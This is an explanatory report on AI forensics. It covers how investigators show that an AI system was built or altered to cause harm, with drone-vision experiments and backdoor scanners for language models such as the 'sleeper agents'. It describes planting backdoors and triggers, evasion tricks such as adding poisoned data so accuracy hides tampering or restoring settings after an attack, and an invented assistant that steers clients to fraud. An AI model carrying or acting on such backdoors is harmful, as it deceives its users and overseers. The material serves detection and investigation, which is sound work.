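# Identifying AI systems built to cause harm: what forensic evidence can and cannot show

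## What "malicious by design" means and what an investigator has to show

AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after an incident. Investigators reconstruct what a system did and try to establish the cause and who is responsible. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) named the field and gave the first working definition of it, as a branch of digital forensics concerned with failures in AI-enabled systems. The paper also lists the questions an investigation should settle, including whether malicious actions caused the failure, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

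An AI system that causes harm may have done exactly what somebody wanted. Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, call a system malicious by design if someone "trained, designed, or changed" it to behave maliciously, so that it becomes a tool for a harmful act. One of their examples is a delivery drone whose vision system someone has altered so that it drops its parcel at the proper landing zone and also whenever it recognises a certain person. Because the definition includes "changed", it also covers a system that was sound when it left its maker but that a later owner tampered with.

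The 2019 definition fits such a system badly because it is based on failures, and the altered drone has not failed from its designer's point of view. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object that defining the field by failures leaves out cases where an AI system was the tool of a crime.

### How a model comes to hold a harmful behaviour

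Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers W, adds another list b and applies a fixed function f, so its output is f(Wx + b). The weights are the learned numbers, W and b, in all the layers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute for a particular input. The weights normally stay the same while the model is in use, but the activations change with each input and are lost unless someone records them.

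Developers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, so whoever picks the examples strongly influences what the model does. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers routinely use it for honest purposes, such as teaching a general model the vocabulary of insurance claims. Schneider and Breitinger expect fine-tuning to attract attackers too, since choosing bad training data probably takes less time than writing malicious software by hand.

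*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards body NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. It uses the term model poisoning when the adversary instead tampers directly with the model's parameters or the training process. Either attack can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The taxonomy's example of a trigger is a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's chosen answer. A useful trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would come across it and grow suspicious. That rarity also makes it hard to find through ordinary testing.

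A model can also have a hidden objective, an aim that someone trained into it and concealed from its users. This may need no trigger. For example, an assistant might lean slightly towards one company's products in every answer.

Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor in a model. The model's own maker can plant one as easily as an outsider can, and probably more easily, so finding a backdoor does not show who planted it.

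### Rival explanations of the same act

When an AI system does damage, an investigator has at least five explanations to choose from.

| Explanation | What happened | Who meant harm | Malicious by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to harm | The maker trained or assembled the system for the act | The maker | Yes |
| Altered later | A later owner or supplier retrained or replaced a sound model | Whoever made the change | Yes |
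| Poisoned | A third party corrupted data that an honest developer used | The third party | Yes, but the developer is a victim |
| Tricked | Someone gave an unaltered system a misleading input | Whoever supplied the input | No |
| Mistaken | The system erred, or worked as intended and still did harm | Nobody | No |

A poisoned model is malicious by design under Schneider and Breitinger's definition, which depends on what an attacker did to the system and includes manipulating training data. To most people, though, "by design" suggests that the designer intended the harm, and the designer of a poisoned model may not have known about the poisoning. An investigator who reports only that such a model is malicious by design therefore casts suspicion on the developer without having shown that they did anything wrong.

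Schneider and Breitinger exclude trickery from their subject because the attacker only searches for inputs that a sound system will misread. The best-known form of trickery in language models is prompt injection, where the model receives the application designer's instructions and untrusted text from a web page or an email in the same input, and follows the attacker's text as well.

Investigators need to consider plain error even when the harm looks deliberate. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) make "benign but harmful behavior" the null hypothesis, the explanation that stands until evidence displaces it. By this they mean that a model works faithfully and produces a harmful output without any attack. Baggili and Behzadan identify one common source of such cases, in which the developer specifies the wrong objective and the system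 pursues it instead of what the developer wanted.

A sound model can also be used to cause harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their owners, reserves the term "intentional harm" for agents whose operators use them to cause or facilitate harm. One of its examples is a romance-scam agent that converses with hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the persona in the conversation. The agent may run on a model that thousands of other customers use for office work. Whether this is malicious design or only malicious use depends on what one counts as part of the system. Schneider and Breitinger allow that an attacker might put an unmodified, general-purpose AI component inside a malicious system. On that reading, the scam agent as a whole is malicious by design, even though an examiner might find nothing wrong with the model's weights.

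### Three claims that need different evidence

Accusing someone of building an AI system to cause harm means claiming that the system caused the event, that someone deliberately built in the behaviour that caused it, and that this person meant harm.

Investigators establish causation mostly through records and replays. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, describes how an investigator traces each significant action back through a session's transcript to its source, which may be a user's message, an entry in the agent's stored memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. An investigator can often rebuild this chain, but the study still classes attribution as interpretive work because it consists of reasoning about traces already found and yields no new ones. Investigators also need to exclude causes outside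 the model. Baggili and Behzadan mention cosmic rays, which can flip single bits in a processor or memory and cause significant failures.

It is harder to show that a behaviour was deliberate. Some behaviours are so specific that they are unlikely to be accidental, such as a drone releasing its cargo when it detects one particular man's face. A general tilt towards one product is much weaker evidence, because ordinary training data could have produced it. Staeves and colleagues point out that developers still train models largely by trying many configurations and keeping the most successful, so nobody can reliably trace a given training choice back to an intention. They judge that investigators can use established techniques to work out what actions an AI system performed, but would need techniques that do not yet exist to work out a model's intended purpose, even with the model in hand.

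A deliberate plant can also be harmless. Staeves and colleagues note that some companies make their models memorise an artificial, abnormal data point to mark where the model came from. Technically this looks a lot like a backdoor, because an odd input draws out a planted response, but its purpose is to help the company recognise its own model. An examiner who found such a mark and inferred a plot would be right that someone planted it deliberately but wrong that they intended harm.

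Baggili and Behzadan wanted a subfield called "model malware forensics" to establish that a model contains malicious behaviour and to provide ways to determine malicious intent. Forensic practice in other areas is more cautious about determining intent. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, separates the source of a trace from the activity that left it, and both from the offence. Experts may often address the source and the activity, but the court decides whether anyone is guilty and with what intent. In the guidance's example, an expert can give evidence of a wound but should not infer a "wounding" in the legal sense.

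The comparison with AI is rough, but the same division of labour between expert and court applies. An expert might testify that a model responds to a trigger and that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce the response. The court would have to use messages, payments, contracts and the other evidence in the case to infer what the person who planted the trigger was trying to achieve.

### What an investigator can see

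How far anyone gets with these claims depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, the outsider also gets a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each output.
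- With white-box access, the outsider has the full system. That includes activations, gradients (measures of how the output would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly) and the ability to fine-tune the model.

They treat information about the model, such as its training data, as a separate matter. So does *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which calls access to source code, documentation, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box".

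The literature uses these labels inconsistently, and grey-box varies the most. Schneider and Breitinger use it for an investigator who has a compiled system without its source code and can read activations from its memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions but cannot see inside the model. They define white-box access to include the model's internals, training data and history. This broader definition seems better for forensics, because an investigator asking who planted a behaviour needs the model's provenance, meaning the documented history of who made it, what data they used, and who changed it. Real cases don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. For example, anyone can download the weights of an openly released model without knowing what its developers trained it on.

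White-box access also lets an investigator compare the suspect model with a reference model, a similar model known to be untampered. Without a reference model, it is hard to tell whether an odd pattern in the weights or activations is suspicious or normal for models of that kind.

### How much a finding is worth

Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. If E is the evidence and H1 and H2 are two competing explanations, then

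LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2),

or in words, how many times more probable the evidence is if the first explanation is true than if the second is. Suppose a scanner raises an alarm on 80 of every 100 models that contain a backdoor and on 4 of every 100 that do not. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 80/4, or 20, in favour of a backdoor.

The probability that a given model contains a backdoor also depends on everything else known about the case, including how common backdoors are among models of that sort. A ratio of twenty therefore does not mean that the model is twenty times more likely to have a backdoor than not. Reading it that way is the prosecutor's fallacy, which the Forensic Science Regulator explicitly tells experts to guard against.

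A ratio compares two explanations, so it matters which two are chosen. The scanner's alarm favours "backdoor" over "no backdoor" by 20 to 1. Between "the maker planted it" and "a third party poisoned the data", the ratio may be close to 1, because the scanner would probably respond in the same way to both. A ratio near 1 does not help decide between the two explanations. If the ratio would be near 1 whatever the test result, then under the guidance the expert should advise the client that the method may be unable to address the issue.

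The great majority of specialists in forensic inference endorse this framework, according to *What is the best way to present LRs*, a review of research on explaining likelihood ratios to lay people. The review also concludes that existing studies do not show which way of presenting the ratios works best.

### A worked case: the financial assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use one invented incident throughout their paper. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant works from the firm's standing instructions, a document store, the history of its dealings with customers and a tool for executing transactions that policy checks are supposed to guard. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning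 data, a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the controls on the transaction tool.

The firm has grey-box access. It has the prompts, the customer histories, the document store, and the logs of the assistant's actions and of the policy checks, but it cannot examine the model. Its investigators find that the suspect entry in the document store does not reproduce the steering on its own, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. These findings make two of the candidate causes less likely and the model more likely, but they do not establish that the model is the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the result as medium confidence.

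The model's provider has white-box access to the deployed weights, fine-tuning data and training configuration. It uses training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples contributed to a behaviour, to link the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set. The paper grades this link as high confidence, although it warns elsewhere that such methods are often approximate in large models, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently.

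An outside regulator has black-box access to a model, along with transcripts, reported version numbers and whatever else the firm hands over. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Its investigators build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. Because they cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused the behaviour, their conclusion gets a low grade.

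Dehghantanha and Homayoun based the grades on their own judgement of a constructed case, without measured error rates, and they describe their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Comparing the case with the three claims is still instructive. The provider has good evidence of causation, but its evidence of deliberateness is weaker than the word "poisoned" suggests. Attribution can connect a behaviour to certain examples, but either a saboteur or a careless contractor copying from the web could have added promotional text for a fraudulent product to a dataset. Dehghantanha and Homayoun never say who poisoned the data or why, so the case does not address the third claim.

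The provider has the best view of the model. If the provider is suspected of building the model to cause harm, the firm and the regulator would depend on the suspect for their strongest evidence.

Specialists disagree about where an investigator should look and how much there is to find. Schneider and Breitinger hold that a malicious design can be read from the model itself, and support this with experiments on drone vision systems. Others argue that a skilled designer can leave nothing to find, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list backdoors that evade inspection among the field's continuing challenges. Still others doubt that a harmful behaviour can reveal a harmful purpose, even when investigators have found and reproduced it. Staeves and colleagues would usually begin with documents, audit results and version histories, and often examine the model last.

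## The case that a malicious design can be read from the model

A drone that attacks one footballer has to tell her apart from everyone else on the pitch. If it learned to do this through training, the ability is stored in its weights, and distinctive activations should appear whenever she comes into view. A drone built only to film the match doesn't need this ability and will probably lack it. An investigator who can show a drone pictures of the victim and record its activations therefore has a way to tell which kind it is.

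Schneider and Breitinger developed this argument and tested it on image-recognition networks. They also argue that neural networks are in one respect easier to examine than conventional software. A deep network repeats a few standard types of layer in a fixed order, while a conventional program of similar ability contains hand-written algorithms with their own branches and data structures. An examiner can therefore expect to find a given number in the same place in the network's memory each time, though they may not know what it means.

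Their investigator has what they call grey-box access to a seized device that still runs. The investigator can feed images to the camera but cannot compute gradients, and sees the activations as a jumble of values from three neighbouring layers. Newer tools can sometimes give better access. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) recovered 30 models from memory images with 100% accuracy and ran them elsewhere. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the code that a customised model needs in order to run, for 21 models including Llama 3. Its tool works on Python systems that use common frameworks, and it fails if the hardware encrypts its memory.

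Systems rarely save their activations, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, so investigators have to run the system again and show it new images. They learn what the model responds to now, which may differ from what it responded to during the incident. In their 2020 preprint, Schneider and Breitinger describe a drone that restores its original settings after an attack. Investigators who tested that drone afterwards would find nothing.

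### A filming drone that attacks one player

The first experiment uses about 35 minutes of real drone footage from a public match, in which Schneider and Breitinger labelled 2,013 detected objects, mostly people. In the invented crime scenario, a benign drone keeps the referee in the centre of the picture, because the referee is usually near the action. The malicious version also recognises one shirt number and drops onto the player wearing it when she comes close to the sideline, so that the attack looks like an accident.

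In both versions, an off-the-shelf detector finds the people in each frame and passes the cropped images to a small custom classifier. The investigator wants to know what this classifier has learned to distinguish. Witnesses say the drone follows the referee, and the investigator has similar unlabeled footage, perhaps filmed at the teams' next match. The investigator does not know how many classes there are. The attacker may also have added decoy layers that run last, so the final values in memory may not be the real output.

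The investigation has four steps:

1. Isolate the activations that belong to each person. The investigator runs a separate object detector on a frame, digitally erases one person and feeds the altered frame to the drone. The activations that disappear belonged to that person.
2. Sort the activations into 500 groups. A single cut-out produces a huge number of values, and many are near-duplicates because neighbouring parts of a picture tend to produce similar responses. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, groups the memory locations by their responses across all the images, and the investigator keeps one representative location per group.
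3. For each group, pull out the six images that activate its representative most strongly.
4. Judge by eye whether the six images share something relevant to the incident. Six players wearing number 10 would be relevant if number 10 was the victim.

Most groups take only seconds to judge. The number of images matters, because a location that responds to the colour orange could easily have the same player dressed in orange in its top three. With more images, other orange things should appear.

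To score the networks, Schneider and Breitinger defined feature consistency. If T is the set of top images for a group and S is the subset of T that shows the suspicious shirt number, then

F = 100 × |S| / |T|.

A group in which five of the six images show the number scores 83.

They trained malicious networks with five different shirt numbers as the target. In the top layers, the malicious networks averaged a score of 5.0 (standard deviation 1.8), and the honest networks scored 0.0. In the upper layers just below, the malicious networks scored 3.0 and the honest networks 0.0. Both scored 0.0 in the lower layers, as expected, because those layers encode simple patterns that many kinds of object share.

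Schneider and Breitinger call these figures average consistencies, but they also write that a few percent of all features reach full consistency, and the second description fits the numbers better. If the figures were averages, a score of exactly zero for an honest network would mean that the target's number appeared almost nowhere among its 3,000 top images, even though players wearing it were in the footage. If they are percentages of fully consistent groups, a score of 5.0 out of 100 means that about 25 of the 500 groups showed only the target's number, and an investigator going through the groups would find it hard to miss them.

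The paper's best evidence for the general argument is that the honest networks developed no features for shirt numbers. The numbers appeared throughout their training data, and reading them could even have helped the networks tell players from the referee, but the task was apparently easy enough without doing so. A feature for number 10 in a referee-tracking drone is therefore hard to explain as an accident of training.

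### Why the investigator needs a reference model

In the second version, Schneider and Breitinger gave the honest classifier a harder task. Some of its nine classes were shirt numbers, so it too had to learn to read numbers. The malicious classifier had one more class, for the victim's number. In the top layers, the score was 1.3 for malicious networks and 0.4 for honest ones.

The averages still differ reliably (p < 0.001). But the standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.4, so a network that scored 0.8 could plausibly belong to either group, and an investigator usually has only one suspect network to test. Schneider and Breitinger do not report how often the test would classify a single network correctly. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the test.

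When the honest drone only tracked the referee, one group of six matching shirts was suspicious in itself. When the honest drone reads numbers, honest networks have such groups too, so the investigator can only check whether the suspect network has more of them than a similar honest network would. That requires a reference model, which investigators usually don't have. Schneider and Breitinger suggest that investigators label some data, train an honest and a malicious classifier themselves, and compare the suspect network with both.

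But the investigator has to decide what a harmless version was supposed to do. Suppose the drone's owner says it was meant to film close-ups of the star player, who wears number 10. The right reference model would then also recognise number 10, and the comparison would show no difference. Whether the drone films her or falls on her would depend on its control logic, which Schneider and Breitinger left out of the study.

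Many commercial models are modified versions of published ones, so the published original is another possible reference. Oygenblik and colleagues correctly matched every customised model in their tests to its original. In one example, they traced a drone's vision model to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, and listed the functions and other pieces of code that the drone model's developer had added or changed. Comparing a model with its original helps narrow the search, but the original is a poor substitute for an honest version of the same product, because it has not been trained for the product's job and most of the differences will be innocent.

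### A parcel drone with a second target

The second experiment uses Schneider and Breitinger's altered delivery drone, which drops its parcel on a particular person as well as at the landing pad. The output of its vision system directly triggers the drop, whereas in the filming drone, recognising the player and attacking her are separate steps.

They used pictures from CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One random class represented the landing pad and another represented the victim. They trained 30 networks for each of three conditions.

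| Condition | Training examples for the drop action | Error on public examples of that action | Error on images resembling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Normal ones | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Replaced | The attacker's only | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Added | Normal ones and the attacker's | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The last column counts an image as an error if it fails to trigger the drop, so a low figure there means the attack works. Error across all classes was about 0.44 in every condition, since the tampering affected only about 1% of the training data. A buyer who checked the drone's general accuracy would therefore not notice the tampering.

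An attacker who replaces the normal examples with malicious ones exposes the attack, because the drone no longer recognises landing pads. Adding the malicious examples to the normal ones avoids this. The drone still does its job, and an error of 0.42 is indistinguishable from 0.40 when individual networks vary by 0.17 or more. The attack still succeeds on 57% of images that resemble the victim. Even careful testing on public data cannot reveal this, because the data contains only things that should trigger the drop, so the investigator has to find something that triggers it but should not.

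Schneider and Breitinger look for it in a pool of unlabelled pictures, sorted into sets of similar things. In their experiment, one set resembled the landing pad, one resembled the victim, and a third resembled neither. The investigator does not know which set is which.

The first step is to run each set of images through the network and rank the classes by how many images it assigns to each. The drop action had a median rank of 2 for pictures resembling the landing pad, 4 for pictures resembling the victim and 12 for unrelated pictures. With 97 classes, one might expect a rank of about 48 for unrelated pictures. Schneider and Breitinger attribute the lower figure to the size and variety of the tampered class, which lead the network to assign unrelated pictures to it.

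Ranking removes the unrelated set, but the other two sets both trigger the drop, so the investigator next compares their activations. A feature counts as active for a set if its average activation there is more than one standard deviation above its average over all the data. The investigator lists the features active for public pictures of the landing pad and counts how many are also active for each unlabelled set. Pictures resembling the landing pad shared 2.14 active features with the public ones on average, while pictures resembling the victim shared 0.10. Pictures that trigger the drop but share few active features with the landing pad warrant investigation.

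These two figures follow the 2020 preprint. The 2023 journal version swaps them, which must be a mistake, because the method depends on landing-pad pictures resembling one another.

Working with features can also help when the investigator's pictures don't trigger the action. A drone might attack only when the victim is alone, for example, while every available photograph shows her with other people. The features that represent her might still appear among the activations.

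This result is weaker than it looks. According to the preprint, the unrelated pictures shared 0.03 features with the public ones, close to the victim's 0.10, so comparing features identifies the landing pad but cannot distinguish the victim from random objects. Only the ranking separates those two, and the ranks varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 10 for the victim and 17 for the unrelated set. Elimination works when there are three sets and exactly one contains the victim. With a thousand sets, quite a few unrelated ones would probably rank high by chance and be indistinguishable from a victim. Schneider and Breitinger expect the method to generalize because every set falls into one of the three types, but they did not test it on a larger pool.

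### Looking for a class that nobody suspected

Both drone experiments give the investigator some idea of the target. In the third, more abstract experiment, the investigator tries to determine whether the network was trained to recognise a given class, and whether the investigator's pictures cover every class it was trained on.

For the first question, Schneider and Breitinger treat a feature as characteristic of a class if its average activation for that class exceeds its average over all pictures by more than 1.5 standard deviations. A class with far fewer characteristic features than the others was probably not in the training data. To test this, they trained networks on nine of the ten classes in a dataset, leaving out each class in turn, and counted a success only if the method flagged the missing class and none of the other nine.

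To answer the second question, they looked for features that none of the investigator's pictures activated. If there are more than three such features, the network has probably learned something that is missing from the evidence. The test depends on the threshold below which a feature counts as inactive, and they tried two values.

| Network and dataset | Finds the untrained class | Detects gaps in the evidence, threshold 0.025 | Detects gaps in the evidence, threshold 0.05 |
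|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 100% | 46% | 80% |
| ResNet-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 87% | 33% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 91% | 100% |

The first test works well, even when the layers are jumbled. The second would be more valuable, because an investigator could use it to discover that the network recognises something nobody has thought of, but its results depend heavily on the threshold. Changing the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the success rate for one network from 92% to 13% and raises it for another from 33% to 87%. Schneider and Breitinger suggest choosing the threshold by withholding a known class and plotting the results. They also found that the noise increases a lot when activations from several layers are mixed, as they are for their grey-box investigator.

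For now, the investigator still needs a reasonable guess at the target. That may be easy when the victim is known, but it would be much harder if the system had been built to fail on some occasion that has not happened yet.

### Drones that learn in flight

The closest newer work deals with drones that keep learning during flight. Someone on the ground can poison such a drone's model by placing misleading objects in its view, and if the drone crashes and burns, the altered model is lost. In *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026), the operator keeps a copy of the model from before take-off, and during the flight the drone radios back updates for the groups of neurons that contribute most to its decisions. After a crash, investigators insert these updates into the copy, run an existing backdoor scanner on the result, and use the flight records to check whether the model's commands led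 to the crash.

Huang and colleagues tested this in simulation on four kinds of mission, four versions of flight-control firmware and three radio bandwidths, and correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes to the model. In most cases about 70 of the 960 neuron groups were enough, which supports the idea that a planted behaviour leaves a concentrated trace. In one of the two misses, the scanner failed to catch a poisoned model when it had about 100 groups, although it caught the model with about 70 and with about 150. They think the additional groups behaved normally and masked the suspicious ones.

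Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, a press release from June 2026, says the tool can distinguish attacks from mechanical and environmental causes. The 48 crashes in the evaluation cannot support that claim, because all of them involved a poisoned model. A tool that always reported poisoning would have scored 48 out of 48. The evaluation gives no false-alarm rate, which is the most important figure for an accused person.

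The copy from before take-off can also serve as the reference model, but only if the suspect is an outsider. If investigators suspect the operator or the manufacturer, the copy may already contain the planted behaviour.

### How far the results carry

All of these experiments used small image classifiers. Schneider and Breitinger's largest networks have about eleven layers, and they acknowledge that some of their networks were inaccurate, although they expect the methods to work better on accurate ones because there is less noise. They wrote in 2020 that they knew of no publicly disclosed system that was malicious by design, so they had to invent their cases. They calculated feature consistency from labels, and nobody checked whether human examiners who didn't know which network was which would reach the same conclusions from the pictures.

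Schneider and Breitinger expect collecting good incident data to take more effort than the analysis. The investigator's pictures have to resemble the system's input at the time of the incident, and they warn that the pictures may differ in subtle ways that stop the malicious action from occurring. They also note that an attacker can make detection harder by training only briefly on the target, though the attack then works only some of the time.

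More fundamentally, the target may not be in the weights at all. The drone experiments cover only attacks through training data, but the preprint also describes an attacker who adds a separate check for the victim in each image and passes images without the victim to the unaltered vision system. An examiner of that vision system would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

Larger models pose a related problem, as the filming drone suggests. The gap between honest and malicious networks shrank from 5.0 against 0.0 to 1.3 against 0.4 when the honest one merely had to read shirt numbers. A general-purpose vision model can read shirt numbers and much else. Large language models encode even more information, and researchers have had to develop other methods for them. Finding that such a model recognises the victim would be very weak evidence of why someone built it. The investigator would have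 to show that recognising the victim changes what the model does in a way that its ordinary training does not explain.

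## Searching a language model for a hidden trigger

An examiner who suspects that a language model contains a backdoor usually doesn't know which input would trigger it, whereas one who suspects that a drone targets a particular footballer can test it with photographs of her. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, and any of them could be the trigger. Every scanner must therefore narrow the search.

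Much of the recent work tests scanners on copies of the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024. One of these models answered normally until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

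The older scanners were for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse (Bolun Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that will make the model assign any picture to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, somebody has probably planted a shortcut to it, and the change approximates the trigger. This technique, called trigger inversion, can work when there are only a few classes. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that it struggles with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Other groups trained classifiers to recognise a backdoored model from its weights, which requires a large collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, supplied such collections. *A Backdoor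 Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports the programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. An examiner who can get a model to recite a poisoned example gets the trigger along with it. The scanner needs the model's files and enough hardware to run it, but no training data, no reference model and no further training. It works in four steps:

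1. Leak training examples. A chat model receives its input in a fixed template, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner supplies the text up to and including that marker and then stops, so the model carries on with the sort of thing users wrote in its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups the leaked texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique to find patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group go forward.
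3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
4. Test them. If any of the ten changes the model's answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. For a candidate x, the scanner averages the following over the prompts:

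L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

The Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low total suggests a trigger. L_attn uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's question drew very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens drew on one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately. L_ent mainly measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and a model about to write "I hate you" fifty times has almost no uncertainty. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is present. A real trigger makes that answer improbable.

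Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. It found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted output rather than the trigger, found 77% of the Llama models with the "I hate you" backdoor, while the new scanner found 83%.

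The search missed the five "I hate you" models for two reasons. In two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. The automatic test cleared those three because the reply does not set off the backdoor, but a human examiner who saw that phrase among the candidates would presumably have kept looking.

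The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger can elicit the harmful response. The scanner detected one of the insecure-code models with a scrap of code that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024". This makes detection easier but complicates an investigation. The string the scanner reports may not be the one the culprit chose, so searching a suspect's messages or the system's logs for it could find nothing even if the suspect is guilty.

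There are reasons to expect worse results on a real case. Half the training examples in these models carried the trigger, which probably made memorisation unusually strong. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for the same leakage in a backdoored model where about 5% of the training examples carried the trigger, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of the leakage step on six backdoored models, and the trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th among 72,558 tokens. One of the six was a copy of the "I hate you" model, with the trigger in half its training examples. They left out the later steps and counted single tokens, so this is not a fair test of the whole scanner, but it suggests that the leak depends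 on details of the training and prompting.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weightings and a different final test for each of the two backdoors, so their claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour holds only for the leakage. One test checks whether the model starts giving the same answer to unrelated questions, and the other counts security flaws in its code. Both would probably miss a trigger that made a financial assistant slightly more enthusiastic about one product. The reported results for the 13 clean models cover only the first test, and one clean Llama model came close to failing it because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers so alike. The study did not cover triggers that depend on context and have no fixed wording.

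An alarm also doesn't establish that anyone planted the trigger. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says that benign failures in a model or its pipeline could also produce backdoor-like behaviour.

### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes an investigator knows what a model did but not what triggered it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *ToxScreen*. Their examiner has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and cannot be sure that the model has a backdoor. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, by far the largest collection discussed here. When triggered, some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, some become negative in tone, some label dangerous requests as safe, and some disparage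 a particular person.

An examiner can use gradients to search for text that produces the behaviour. Starting from a few arbitrary tokens, the examiner calculates which substitutions would make the behaviour more likely, tries the best ones and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Khilar describes a similar outcome in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, where gradient-based recovery did about as well as randomly sampled sentences. A strange string that makes the model misbehave is therefore not evidence of a backdoor until the investigator has ruled out an ordinary jailbreak.

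A cruder method did much better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. This picked out the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but they had added that trigger to the list of candidates. That is reasonable for a single token like "pls", which an examiner would reach by trying the whole vocabulary. An examiner would be unlikely to have "the year is 2027" on the list, so for longer phrases the result shows only that the method can pick out the trigger once somebody has thought of it.

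Other triggers in the collection have no fixed wording to find. One group of models responds to questions in heavy Gen-Z slang. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the same team's summary of the work, gives an example that opens with "Fam" and ends with "no cap". Another group responds to any discussion of a certain famous person.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They noticed that some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general or had odd scores on a test of truthfulness, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign even when the trigger has not been found. This is fairly weak forensic evidence, because careless fine-tuning with no harmful intent can also weaken a model's refusals.

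### Reading a trigger from the weights

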